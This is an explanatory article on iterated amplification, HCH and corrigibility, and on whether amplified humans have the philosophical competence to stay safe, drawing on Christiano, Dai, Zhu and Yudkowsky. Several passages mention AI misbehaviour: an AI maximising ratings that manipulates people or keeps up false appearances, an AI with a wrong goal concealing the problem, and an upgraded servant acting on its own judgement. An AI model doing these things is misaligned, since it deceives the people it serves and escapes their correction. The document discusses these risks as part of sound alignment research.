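# Metaphilosophical competence and human safety problems in amplified human reasoning

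## How does amplified human reasoning work, and what does it ask of its humans?

Amplified human reasoning is an approach to building safe artificial intelligence (AI) in which the standard of good behaviour comes from human judgement, made more capable than any one person's. Amplifying a reasoner means making it more capable by giving it copies, assistants, time or resources while trying to keep its aims intact. The best-known proposals come from Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). Between 2016 and 2019, Christiano and several other writers, chiefly Wei Dai, Alex Zhu and Rohin Shah, argued on internet forums over whether the humans in such a scheme are themselves safe. People make mistakes in philosophy, their values can change under pressure, and nobody has tested their judgement on most of the questions that a very powerful AI might put to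 them.

### Why start from human judgement?

Engineers usually tell a learning machine what to do by giving it a score to maximise, such as winning a game of Go. Most useful tasks have no such score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of designing a transit system, where a person cannot easily judge the result and the real outcome takes years to appear. An engineer can substitute something measurable, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a machine that maximises this hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

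The opposite approach is to have the machine imitate a person. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), describes the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. A machine given a broad objective can discover powerful new strategies, but if the objective is even slightly wrong, the best strategy for achieving it could be disastrous. Imitation keeps the machine within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk but also limits what the machine can do. Amplification is meant to keep most of the safety of imitation while letting the machine exceed that limit.

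### Approval in place of goals

*Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano's early version of the idea, describes a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. Hugh is the overseer, the human whose judgements train the AI. Arthur chooses every action by estimating how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then taking the one with the highest expected rating.

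Arthur chooses the actions Hugh would approve of, rather than searching for those with the best consequences. At chess he plays the moves that Hugh would think good, so he can play no better than the weaker of the two. In exchange, Christiano's approach makes Hugh's job much easier. Hugh judges only the next step, whereas someone who judges outcomes directly must in principle be able to evaluate the entire future. Mistakes in the set-up also tend to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly too and somebody notices, but a machine with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to conceal the problem.

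How Hugh rates actions still matters a lot. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh's values and Arthur's predictions are both fine, but Hugh's method of rating ignores how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

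To get beyond Hugh's own ability, Christiano lets him use many assistants and take a long time to think, and one approval-directed system can help to bootstrap the next. This requires a weak overseer to recognise a real improvement and approve of handing over to a stronger overseer. Christiano also worried that a person who thinks for very long, or who finds himself inside a thought experiment, may come to care about different things, so he preferred a few hours at a desk. Twelve years later, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats the intuition about approval and the training method that Christiano later developed as separate foundations of his programme. It addresses readers who doubt the training method.

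### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano's essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which first appeared in January 2016, describes an ideal for the judgement of an overseer who may use assistants. It gives Hugh a question-answering machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. This idealised tree is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, in an interview with Filan (2021), explained that one model of a good answer is the answer a human would give with more thought and more resources, and that copies who take sub-questions are a way of supplying both.

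Readers of the essay asked how the recursion stops, since no copy does any work if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. A commenter called Vaniver replied that a sensible Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he asks for three lemmas that would prove it. A copy with a hard lemma asks for smaller ones, until some copy sees a proof and the copies pass the answers back up.

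Another commenter, cousin_it, raised the worse problem that more than one pattern of answers may satisfy the definition. In one such pattern, the machine returns a message that brainwashes its reader into returning the same message. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't specify a single HCH when the chain of questions never ends, and that excluding any bad solutions would take work.

Christiano called HCH the best way he then had to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but conceded that it had plenty of problems. He hoped that practical versions would stay true to the human's judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". However, a more guarded human makes the system less capable.

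### Amplify, imitate, repeat

Nobody can run an endless tree, but Christiano's iterated amplification is a scheme for training an AI to approximate one. Each round amplifies a human with AI assistants, then trains the next AI to imitate the result. Christiano and colleagues work out the scheme for question answering. Here, H is the human and X is the current AI.

1. H receives a question, thinks of a sub-question that would help, and puts it to X. After a fixed number of sub-questions H writes an answer.
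2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict which sub-questions H asks and how H combines the replies. This saves the human's time.
3. H′ and X together answer a large number of further questions.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the splitting.

The four processes run in parallel. At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn only what H can do alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer. At each point H with several copies of X is modestly better than X by itself, and X keeps learning to match this combination as it improves. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

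Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing itself. Its neural network proposes moves, a search procedure uses the proposals to find better moves, and the network learns to imitate the search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, iterated amplification has no outside check. Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is implicit in the way the human coordinates the copies. X therefore learns to give whatever answers H treats as good.

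Their experiments did not test this. They trained X on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a graph of 64 points, and it learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits the problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. The results show even less about whether a human's judgement would be sound, because the shortest path is the same whoever is looking for it.

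### Which charity?

An invented case shows where human judgement enters. A donor asks which of two charities to fund. One treats malaria in children who are alive now. The other works to prevent pandemics, and most of the people it would help are not yet born. The person at the top of the tree splits the question into ten parts: what each charity costs to run, how good the evidence is, how many people each would save, and so on. One of the ten parts is how to weigh people not yet born against people alive today. Ten copies take a part each and split it into ten, and their helpers do the same once more. With three levels below the root the tree uses

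1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

consultations, counting the one at the root. A thousand of them are leaves, where somebody has to answer without asking anyone else.

The total work in a tree grows very quickly as levels are added. In the discussion of HCH, cousin_it asked Christiano what ten levels could do if each person had ten queries and one day to think. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 working days, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, but added that this depends on the human and that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus.

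Suppose the copies in the charity tree establish beyond doubt that the gift would save either 10 living children through the malaria charity or 50 future people through the pandemic charity. If *w* is the weight of a future person's life relative to a living person's, the pandemic charity is the better choice when 50*w* > 10, or *w* > 0.2. More research into costs or vaccines can change this threshold, but it can't determine *w*.

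The copy who holds the question about *w* can split it again. Does a benefit matter less because it comes later? Is it good to bring a happy person into existence, or only to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway? What if the gift itself changes who is born? Splitting may help, since it can expose a confusion or show the donor that two firm convictions conflict. But each of these is also a philosophical question. However deep the tree goes, some copy at a leaf must accept or reject a premise about value, or some copy higher up must decide how to weigh the replies against each other. A thousand copies of one person share that person's blind spots, so they don't help in the way a thousand different advisers might.

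Christiano and colleagues reach the same point in their own example, a comparison of two transit designs. They divide the question into usefulness, cost and risks, then divide cost further. One of the lowest entries is "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much more we value something just because it comes sooner. They do not present this as a defect. Combining the answers requires value judgements, and they hope that X will learn these along with everything else.

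### Trying to help, and accepting correction

The donor need not be the person who trained the AI. The user is the person the finished AI serves. The overseer might be an engineer at a technology company, and the user could be any member of the public. Christiano came to require different things of the overseer and the user.

Christiano's standard for the AI itself is intent alignment, which means that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) he compares such an AI with a devoted human assistant. An assistant who buys apples, thinking the employer likes them, is still aligned if the employer actually prefers oranges, because alignment concerns motives, not knowledge. An aligned AI can make moral errors too, and Christiano wanted the term to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants from other problems, such as "solving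 philosophy". So an AI that sincerely tries to help the donor but adopts a mistaken value of *w* is still intent-aligned.

Christiano also wants the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it helps people stay informed, correct it and keep effective control. In *Corrigibility* (2017) he argues that this property tends to reinforce itself. An AI with only a rough idea of the overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better, and will build its successors accordingly. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps correct themselves. The same tendency is supposed to manage any gradual drift in values as amplification proceeds. The argument is strong when the AI misunderstands the overseer's preferences. Corrigibility gives much less protection when the AI understands them correctly but the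 overseer is wrong, because the AI's corrections bring it closer to what the overseer prefers.

### What the scheme assumes of its people

Most of the stated assumptions about humans concern ability. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person can identify smaller components of a task and can do very small instances of it, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Christiano and colleagues add that a person working with several copies of the agent X must do better than one copy alone, though any improvement is enough.

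Cotra's condition is more demanding. She assumes that there is a threshold of general capability above which a person with enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, and that at least some human experts are above it. When she wrote, a non-profit called Ought was gathering evidence on this. The claim is strong even for science, and for a question like the value of *w*, it is not obvious what would count as a solution.

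The assumption that the human at the start has good values is easier to miss. Cotra also requires that each round of training and each round of amplification preserve alignment, and her condition on training begins "Given an aligned agent H". It follows by induction that the final system is aligned if that human is aligned and every step preserves alignment.

### Two different doubts

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the steps of the induction by arguing that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He imagined a bureaucracy of people who each work for one day, pass messages along and never see the whole. If these people, who have learned at most some algebra by evening, jointly produced an advanced method for training neural networks, none of them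 could tell whether it served good or bad ends.

He also doubted that the copying would be safe. He thought an imitation of Christiano that was only five IQ points duller would probably be safe, but one that merely passes for human in conversation could have any harmful property that a human examiner can't detect. A machine able to imitate a person exactly would already have to be dangerously powerful.

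Christiano replied that he had never relied on aligned parts adding up to an aligned whole. He thought that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and that the task is to build weak agents without harmful optimisation and then combine them without introducing any. He agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and that he needed other safeguards. Both men saw most of this as a technical disagreement, and Christiano proposed experiments to settle part of it.

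Yudkowsky nevertheless accepted that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly that human's alignment properties, and he counted Christiano among the people he would trust with "the keys to the universe" and expect to get them back from. The doubt associated with Dai and Zhu starts from that concession and applies even if the copies are perfect and the tree combines their work without loss. If the original person would settle on a badly wrong value of *w*, so will every copy who meets the question. The copies also work in circumstances the original never faced, with far more power at stake and questions no human has had to answer before, and a person who is trustworthy in ordinary life may not be trustworthy there.

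## What is metaphilosophical competence?

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. By this description, choosing *w* in the charity case, the weight of a future person's life relative to a living person's, is philosophy. Economists know how to estimate the cost of a mosquito net, but nobody has a comparable procedure for choosing *w*.

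Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well. Academic philosophers also call it "philosophy of philosophy" or "philosophical methodology". *The Unexamined Philosophy Is Not Worth Doing*, an introduction to recent work in the field, notes that Timothy Williamson rejects the word "metaphilosophy" because he thinks investigating philosophical method cannot be philosophically neutral. If he is right, anyone who writes down a standard of good philosophical reasoning, whether to test a person or to program a machine, takes sides on some philosophical questions.

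### Two meanings of one term

Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about philosophical problems. Metaphilosophical competence would then be the ability to reason well about metaphilosophy, for instance to work out how an AI could learn to do philosophy, and Dai uses the terms this way. Zhu used "metaphilosophical competence" much more broadly in 2018, to mean the ability to reach true beliefs fairly quickly under deep uncertainty and avoid irreversible mistakes. He was most worried about epistemic pits, which are badly wrong conclusions that a reasoner would abandon only after an extremely long time, or never. He had first called this ability "rationality", but people complained that the word already had too many meanings.

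Dai raised his objection in a comment on Zhu's post *My take on agent foundations* (2018). He thought the new usage would confuse readers, since Zhu seemed to be describing a combination of rationality and philosophical competence. Zhu agreed that he was, but defended combining them. He thought rationality, philosophical competence and metaphilosophical competence overlap so much that anyone with enough of one has enough of all three. He reasoned that a good enough philosopher will be good at metaphilosophy, since it is part of philosophy, and will also work out what it means to act rationally and then do so.

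Zhu admitted that the step from rationality to philosophical competence was the least obvious. To support it, he compared philosophy to a science with very poor data. The data are people's intuitions about what a concept should mean, and a philosophical theory is a hypothesis that fits them well or badly. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and deontology, which judges acts by duties and prohibitions, both fit a good share of our moral intuitions. Zhu thought both theories were far from satisfactory, but that progress in philosophy was as real as progress in science.

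Dai found this plausible but not convincing, and gave counterexamples. Someone might discover an algorithm for doing philosophy but be unable to run it efficiently in their head. A robot might contain a module that works out exactly what rationality requires but is connected only to a loudspeaker. Dai also asked where the intuitions come from. People start with different ones, and having good ones seems to be an important part of philosophical competence, but it isn't obvious that being rational would supply them.

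An invented case shows how the two uses differ. A brilliant economist grew up in a movement whose first principle is that only people alive today matter, so *w* = 0. She finds every error in the charities' accounts, responds correctly to new evidence about vaccines and never contradicts herself, but she has never asked whether the principle is true. If she sits at the top of the charity tree, she chooses the malaria charity no matter how many future people the pandemic charity would save, because 50*w* and 5,000,000*w* are both zero.

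She lacks metaphilosophical competence in Zhu's sense, which is reason enough not to amplify her. Dai's terms let us describe the failure more precisely. She has much of what people ordinarily call rationality, but she is a poor philosopher on at least one question. We don't know how good she is at metaphilosophy, since she might have written the best existing account of how philosophers reason and exempted her own creed from it. She might also concede in a seminar that the arguments for the creed are bad and still act on it, like the robot with the loudspeaker. These differences matter to anyone who wants to help her, because a better argument may persuade someone who has never heard one but won't help someone who ignores arguments.

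Zhu could reply that a sufficiently rational economist would have questioned the principle. But the claim then depends mostly on the word "sufficiently", because anyone who fails to question the principle counts as not yet rational enough. His usage is convenient for describing what an amplified person must be like, but it helps little in finding or training such a person.

### Answers, minds or a theory

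Dai worried about the underlying problem for years before Zhu named it. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he considered an AI powerful enough to determine how humanity uses the resources of the universe. Such an AI would need correct moral philosophy to identify what is worth creating, and moral philosophy depends on questions about consciousness and metaphysics. It would also need sound decision theory and epistemology, or it might keep making the same poor decisions forever. Dai saw three ways its builders could deal with these open problems, and in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) he recalled that he had initially thought there were no others.

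The builders of an AI could solve philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers, an approach Dai called normative AI. But philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet from now until the end of the universe. Dai could name a few, such as how to treat agents that can copy themselves, but asked what other problems everyone might be missing.

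A black-box metaphilosophical AI instead uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve its philosophical problems, without its builders understanding what "doing philosophy" is. Dai put Christiano's early proposal in this category. The proposal was to define an AI's goal, roughly, as whatever a person would conclude after very long reflection in good conditions, so the builders would need no theory of how that person does philosophy. Iterated amplification has the same feature, because the AI learns to reproduce the human's judgements and nobody has to explain what makes them sound.

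Dai worried in general that people cannot easily test or repair a black box, because they don't understand it. His more specific worry about Christiano's design was that the AI seemed to need superhuman power before it could work out what the reflecting person would conclude. Its builders would then have no safe way to test it, and nothing would obviously stop it from causing a disaster before it became philosophically competent.

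The remaining option is a white-box metaphilosophical AI, whose builders understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising option, partly because so few people had tried it that nobody could say it was beyond human ability. But he wasn't optimistic, because there was no visible progress. He concluded that people probably could not solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter.

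Commenters on the post tested each of these judgements. One proposed keeping the philosophers and the AI separate. Engineers would first learn to simulate human brains accurately and test the simulated people in the ordinary way, so the AI would only have to protect the simulation and carry out its conclusions. Dai replied that cruder AI modelled on the brain would likely arrive before accurate simulations, making the plan too late.

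A defender of black-box designs denied that the AI had to be superhuman. He asked his opponent to imagine serving a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. A human servant could gather resources, avoid anything the alien would find terrible and leave it in control, all without mastering its ethics. The opponent agreed that this could work while the servant was weaker than the alien, but objected that the alien might come to trust the servant and upgrade his mind beyond its own. The servant might then decide that his model of the alien's values was good enough to act on directly, and be subtly and disastrously wrong. The defender answered that minds would improve in small steps, so a slightly weaker servant could notice the flaw and report it before a stronger one could act on it.

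This reply is persuasive for flaws that a slightly weaker reasoner can recognise, but a philosophical error may not look like an error at any step, particularly if the overseer who receives the report shares it. On the other hand, the defender's complaint about normative AI seems right. Programmed answers must hold up in an enormous range of unforeseen situations, and a wrong one may be impossible to correct. He regarded the black-box approach as closer to cognitive enhancement, which leaves the philosophical problems unsolved but keeps something close to a human in charge while people work on them.

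A different objection to white-box designs used the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit found that plausible premises about the value of populations lead to the view that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Many philosophers have tried to escape this result. The commenter pointed out that it breaks no rule of inference, and that people reject it because it conflicts with their values. An algorithm for philosophy would therefore need to include those values, and the white-box design would again become a mixture of programmed answers and reliance on human minds. The objection is strong against any procedure meant to settle *w* without taking anyone's values as input, but weaker against a theory of how people should revise their values in response to arguments, since that theory could start from their intuitions.

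### What is philosophical reasoning like?

By 2019 Dai had several overlapping descriptions of what a white-box design would have to capture. One compares philosophy to how people handle distribution shift, a change from the kinds of situation in which a judgement was formed to unfamiliar ones. A machine-learning system often answers an unfamiliar input confidently, even though the answer may be close to random. People sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused. Someone who asks for the first time whether insects deserve moral concern can stop and reason about it, whereas a machine might simply apply the patterns it has already learned.

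A commenter thought ordinary probability theory could explain this confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, an observer becomes almost certain that it always will. One tail then makes the observer less certain, and the feeling of confusion prompts some more exploration before the next bet. The example covers only surprises among possibilities the observer had already considered, but philosophical confusion often arises because nobody has thought of the right possibility yet.

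Dai also describes philosophy as a general but painfully slow method of solving problems. A lifetime seems too short for one person to reach justified confidence on many philosophical questions. The best use of such a slow method is to find faster ones. Philosophers once tried to answer questions about nature one at a time, and did much better when they worked out how to do science. Dai hopes that philosophy could also find a faster method for answering philosophical questions.

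Dai describes this slowness more precisely by comparing philosophy with debate. In mathematics a proof can end a dispute, perhaps after a round or two of correcting errors, but in philosophy each argument can be met with a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every question. He likens this to a General Turing Machine, a theoretical computer that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike an ordinary computer, which prints its answer and halts, this machine can change what it has already printed. It counts as having solved a problem if its output eventually stops changing and is correct. For example, it might print 1 as the value of *w*, change this to 0.1 after a month, and change it again to 0.6 after a century. Even if 0.6 is correct and never changes again, an observer can't tell that the machine has finished.

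Someone who had only one such machine, and no other way to solve important problems, would want to understand it and make copies. If they couldn't, they would protect it. Dai sees the same impulse in proposals to halt technological progress, or to have an AI take its goals from simulated people in a safe virtual environment.

Another possibility is to train a machine to imitate philosophers. In Dai's model, a philosopher proposes new ideas and arguments, evaluates existing ones, and is changed by the experience in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. Machine learning might capture the evaluation, and an engineer could then replace the other two parts with a search for the argument that scores highest. Dai could not see how anyone could be confident that this would avoid disaster in the long run. But the other two parts are very hard to learn, because records contain few examples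 of truly new ideas and don't show the change inside the philosopher. Iterated amplification has this problem because its AI learns from what people write down.

One reader asked how anyone would know they had "solved" metaphilosophy. He suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, testing them against held-out examples of human reasoning, and gaining confidence if the models kept agreeing. But Dai wanted an understanding of philosophy at least as good as our current understanding of mathematics or science. Models that agree could all share an error, including a failure on a whole class of problems that nobody has discovered yet.

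Other writers doubt the description itself. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and separating out manageable parts for a science to answer, but bad at finding answers. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* gives a related account in which philosophical reasoning finds good ways of dividing a subject into parts, and philosophy as a discipline does this for reality as a whole. Both accounts fit the historical cases in which part of philosophy became a science. They fit *w* less well, because a donor who has divided that question into parts still needs a number. In the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a participant went further and thought it plausible that no correct way of doing philosophy exists, and that people make it up from their starting assumptions and surroundings. If so, amplification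 would have no single competence to preserve.

### A mathematical standard for part of it

Zhu hoped that mathematics could define at least some of what he meant. The agent foundations research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, looked for exact definitions of good reasoning and decision-making. Zhu read the programme as an attempt to write formal specifications of metaphilosophical competence, though many people assumed that MIRI wanted to build an AI out of the resulting definitions. Engineers could then ask whether some other system, such as a neural network that nobody can interpret, satisfies these specifications.

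His example was logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.3 means 30% confidence. Roughly, a reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

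Suppose somebody proves a statement, but the reasoner keeps pricing it at 0.3 forever. A trader who reads the proof can buy one share a day, paying 0.3 for something worth 1. After *n* days the profit is 0.7*n*, which grows without limit, so the reasoner fails the criterion. Zhu's idea is that a reasoner is permanently stuck in an epistemic pit exactly when a trader can exploit a pattern like this. He therefore took the criterion to be an exact definition of not being stuck forever. The known algorithm that meets it is hopelessly slow, but Zhu thought its main purpose was to show that the criterion can be met.

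The definition sets no limit on how long escaping a pit can take. A reasoner could keep a false belief for a million years and still satisfy the criterion as long as it eventually gave the belief up, but the delay would be bad for the people living under that reasoner. The economist's principle is also a problem, because the traders profit when proofs constrain what can be true, and no proof from premises that everyone accepts seems likely to settle *w*. If her mathematics is perfect, the criterion gives no reason to think she will ever reconsider.

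Dai objected more broadly that MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty was ordinary philosophical research, which might improve an AI's general rationality but would not make it good at philosophy. On his definitions, MIRI could solve every open problem on its list and still be unable to build a philosophically competent AI. Another commenter thought Zhu had overestimated the role of formal checking. In this commenter's view, the aim was to understand what good reasoning is before building something that does it, much as rocket engineers need calculus and orbital mechanics to know what they are doing.

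### Weak and strong competence

In a later exchange, writers on AI safety divided philosophical competence into weak and strong kinds, according to the questions it answers. Weak philosophical competence is skill with complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers but that nobody can currently test, such as how many lives pandemic prevention will save over the next century. A clear framework leads to better predictions on these questions. Strong philosophical competence covers every philosophical question, including those in metaethics that seem to have no empirical basis, and is needed to choose *w*.

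The writer who proposed the distinction expected AI systems to acquire weak competence before they became strongly superintelligent. Weak competence is useful for many tasks and would also help with intent alignment research. Experimenters can select for it by setting problems whose answers they know but the system doesn't. The writer made no such prediction about strong competence, though Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* suggests that superintelligent AI might be philosophically competent by default. A critic pointed out that high-energy physics fits the definition of weak competence, so a system could excel at physics and still do things that well-informed people would find terrible. The writer agreed that skill in one field would prove little, but thought that skill in several fields for which the system had no special training would be better evidence.

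The distinction explains why testing is so much harder for a question like *w*. A test needs an answer key, and nobody has one for strong competence that everyone accepts.

### Can anyone measure it in people?

Researchers can check whether irrelevant factors change philosophers' judgements even without an answer key. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order of the cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by shoving a man into its path.

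People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then to condemn Switch as well. Those who saw Switch first tended to accept it and then condemn Push. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 54% of professional philosophers rated the two cases alike when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. The differences in the effect between groups were small enough to be explained by chance. Cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or a girl, gave similar results. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

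A gap of 19 percentage points means that at least 19% of these philosophers would have compared the cases differently in the other order. The person at the top of an amplification tree also reads replies in some order, which could affect their judgement too. But the experiments don't show which of the two judgements was wrong, and people with no philosophical skill could still be perfectly stable, as the economist would be in giving the same answer about future people every time.

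One natural defence is that philosophers do better when they stop to think. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, using the trolley problem again and a version of a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original puzzle, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Half the participants read the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people sure to die under the safe programme. The outcomes are identical, but people tend to prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

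Wording and order substantially affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, and philosophers were no less susceptible than academics from other fields. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other versions or descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects. Familiarity with the cases and self-reported expertise did not reduce them either, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, which adds that later studies have confirmed the findings. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) found that specialists' expertise on free will did not remove the influence of irrelevant factors such as personality on their judgments.

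Philosophers do have an advantage on tests of reflection, where a typical question has a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would expose. *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a study of 4,000 people by Livengood and colleagues (2010), in which those with philosophical training did up to three times better on such tests. People who enjoy checking their answers may be more likely to study philosophy, so the result doesn't prove that training helps. Still, it suggests that philosophical competence has several parts, as Dai suspected, and that people who are good at catching their own arithmetic slips can still be swayed by the order of examples when they make moral judgements. None of these studies measured what philosophers do over months, when they write, face criticism and revise. An amplification scheme that gives each copy a short working session would be more like these experiments than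 like a philosopher's career.

Disagreement offers another indirect measure. In their 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, 100 philosophical questions. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (about 23%) responded. About 80% gave the realist answer that the external world exists and we can know about it. On moral theory, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 37% virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Respondents could choose more than one. On Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% only one.

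If exactly one of the three moral theories is correct, at least 63% of these philosophers did not favour it. A person chosen for amplification because of professional standing would therefore have a good chance of holding a mistaken theory. This disagreement does not show that the philosophers reason badly. They may start from different intuitions, and some of the questions may not have a single right answer. A survey of philosophers will also overrepresent hard questions, because the questions philosophers settle often become part of a science. Agreement would also be poor evidence of good reasoning if it came from a shared education.

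## Is it safe to give one person vastly more power and intelligence?

A philosopher with a mistaken theory usually does little harm, because colleagues object and most people never act on the theory. In 2018 Zhu proposed a thought experiment that removes these protections. Suppose you could press a button and name a person, who would then become 10^15 (a million billion) times more powerful. Zhu left the details open, but he had in mind a mix of faster thought, greater intelligence and far more resources, enough for that person to easily overpower the rest of the world.

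Zhu expected some choices of person to be catastrophic and others perhaps acceptable. He found this striking because anyone chosen with the button would have a human genome and upbringing, and would almost certainly care about humanity's future. If amplifying such a person can still end in disaster, human values are not enough to make a powerful agent safe. One commenter thought that even the shared concern for humanity was an illusion. A tenth-century monk might hope for Judgement Day to come soon, and a warlord might hope that his tribe conquers its neighbours. Both care about some humans, but neither wants a future that Zhu's readers would call good.

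### Pits, irreversible acts and lack of time

Zhu mainly feared that the amplified person would fall into an epistemic pit and stay there. Greater intelligence does not necessarily make someone more rational or better at philosophy, and Zhu was especially doubtful that people would give up their ideologies. Humanity has not obviously fallen into a permanent pit, but he thought this was because no single ideology has dominated the world. Most people have to deal with others who disagree with them, but someone with permanent and decisive power doesn't, and will learn from other people only if they both want true beliefs and are good at finding them.

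A person might climb out of a pit after a thousand years and do better from then on, unless they have done something irreversible in the meantime. Zhu's examples were genocide, rebuilding society so that it can never leave a pit, and creating a superintelligence without appreciating the risks. He thought the last was the most disastrous, though its danger was the least obvious.

The amplified person could try to learn to reason well before doing anything else. Zhu imagined someone who knows they are not yet fully competent, works out a formal specification of metaphilosophical competence, and then builds a successor that provably meets it. The plan might succeed if it took a few seconds, but if it took years, the person would have to deal with nuclear threats and engineered viruses, and would be making irreversible decisions before having learned how to make them. Zhu sketched someone who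 keeps strengthening an AI to handle each emergency and realises the mistake too late.

He thought machines faced the same danger. A superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips would also want any more powerful successor it builds to avoid pits and irreversible mistakes. But it might not recognise how much this matters until it had built a bad successor.

The economist from the charity case, who gives future people's lives a weight of *w* = 0, shows how these dangers combine. In ordinary life, following her principle means, at worst, that she sends one donation to the wrong charity. If the button selects her, she can spend the whole world's resources on people alive today and use up what later generations would have needed. Nobody can make her reconsider, and the people she harms don't exist yet.

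### Fewer than a hundred people

Zhu guessed that fewer than 100 living people would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe after being given vastly more power and intelligence. He held this view weakly and said he might revise the number to fewer than ten, or to zero. He thought he might feel comfortable amplifying the most competent person alive once humanity had made enough progress in metaphilosophy. He would also go ahead with amplification if humanity were otherwise clearly about to destroy itself.

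He suspected that much of the disagreement about AI safety comes from different estimates of this number. Someone who thinks a great many people could safely receive this power tends to expect that machine learning, which trains systems on human examples and judgements, can produce safe AI. Someone who thinks almost nobody could will want to understand good reasoning first, for example through MIRI's agent foundations research, and will be more pessimistic about the outcome.

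### Is the world as it stands any safer?

Christiano asked Zhu whether pressing the button, and so giving great power to the hundredth-best person, would be much worse than the status quo, and if so, why. Anyone who says yes must think the world as it stands tends to arrive at good answers. Christiano offered several possible reasons why it might. A diverse population may generate many ideas, and people may recognise the good ones even if they could not have invented them. Or people may be unable to recognise good ideas, but the groups that hold them may outcompete their rivals. Or understanding may advance "one funeral at a time", because children start out with less baggage than their parents.

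An empowered person who believed any of these explanations could act on it by creating many people to generate ideas, letting groups that disagree compete, or raising the next generation in safety and then handing over power. Christiano thought that, for each explanation, more than 10% of people would endorse it and use their power accordingly. He also thought that more than 1% would let the world continue its present course of deliberation, and that many of them would make easy improvements such as preventing nuclear war. These people would need a healthy respect for business as usual rather than metaphilosophical competence. Christiano added that confidence in the status quo is itself a strong metaphilosophical claim, and he did not see why Zhu would trust it over others.

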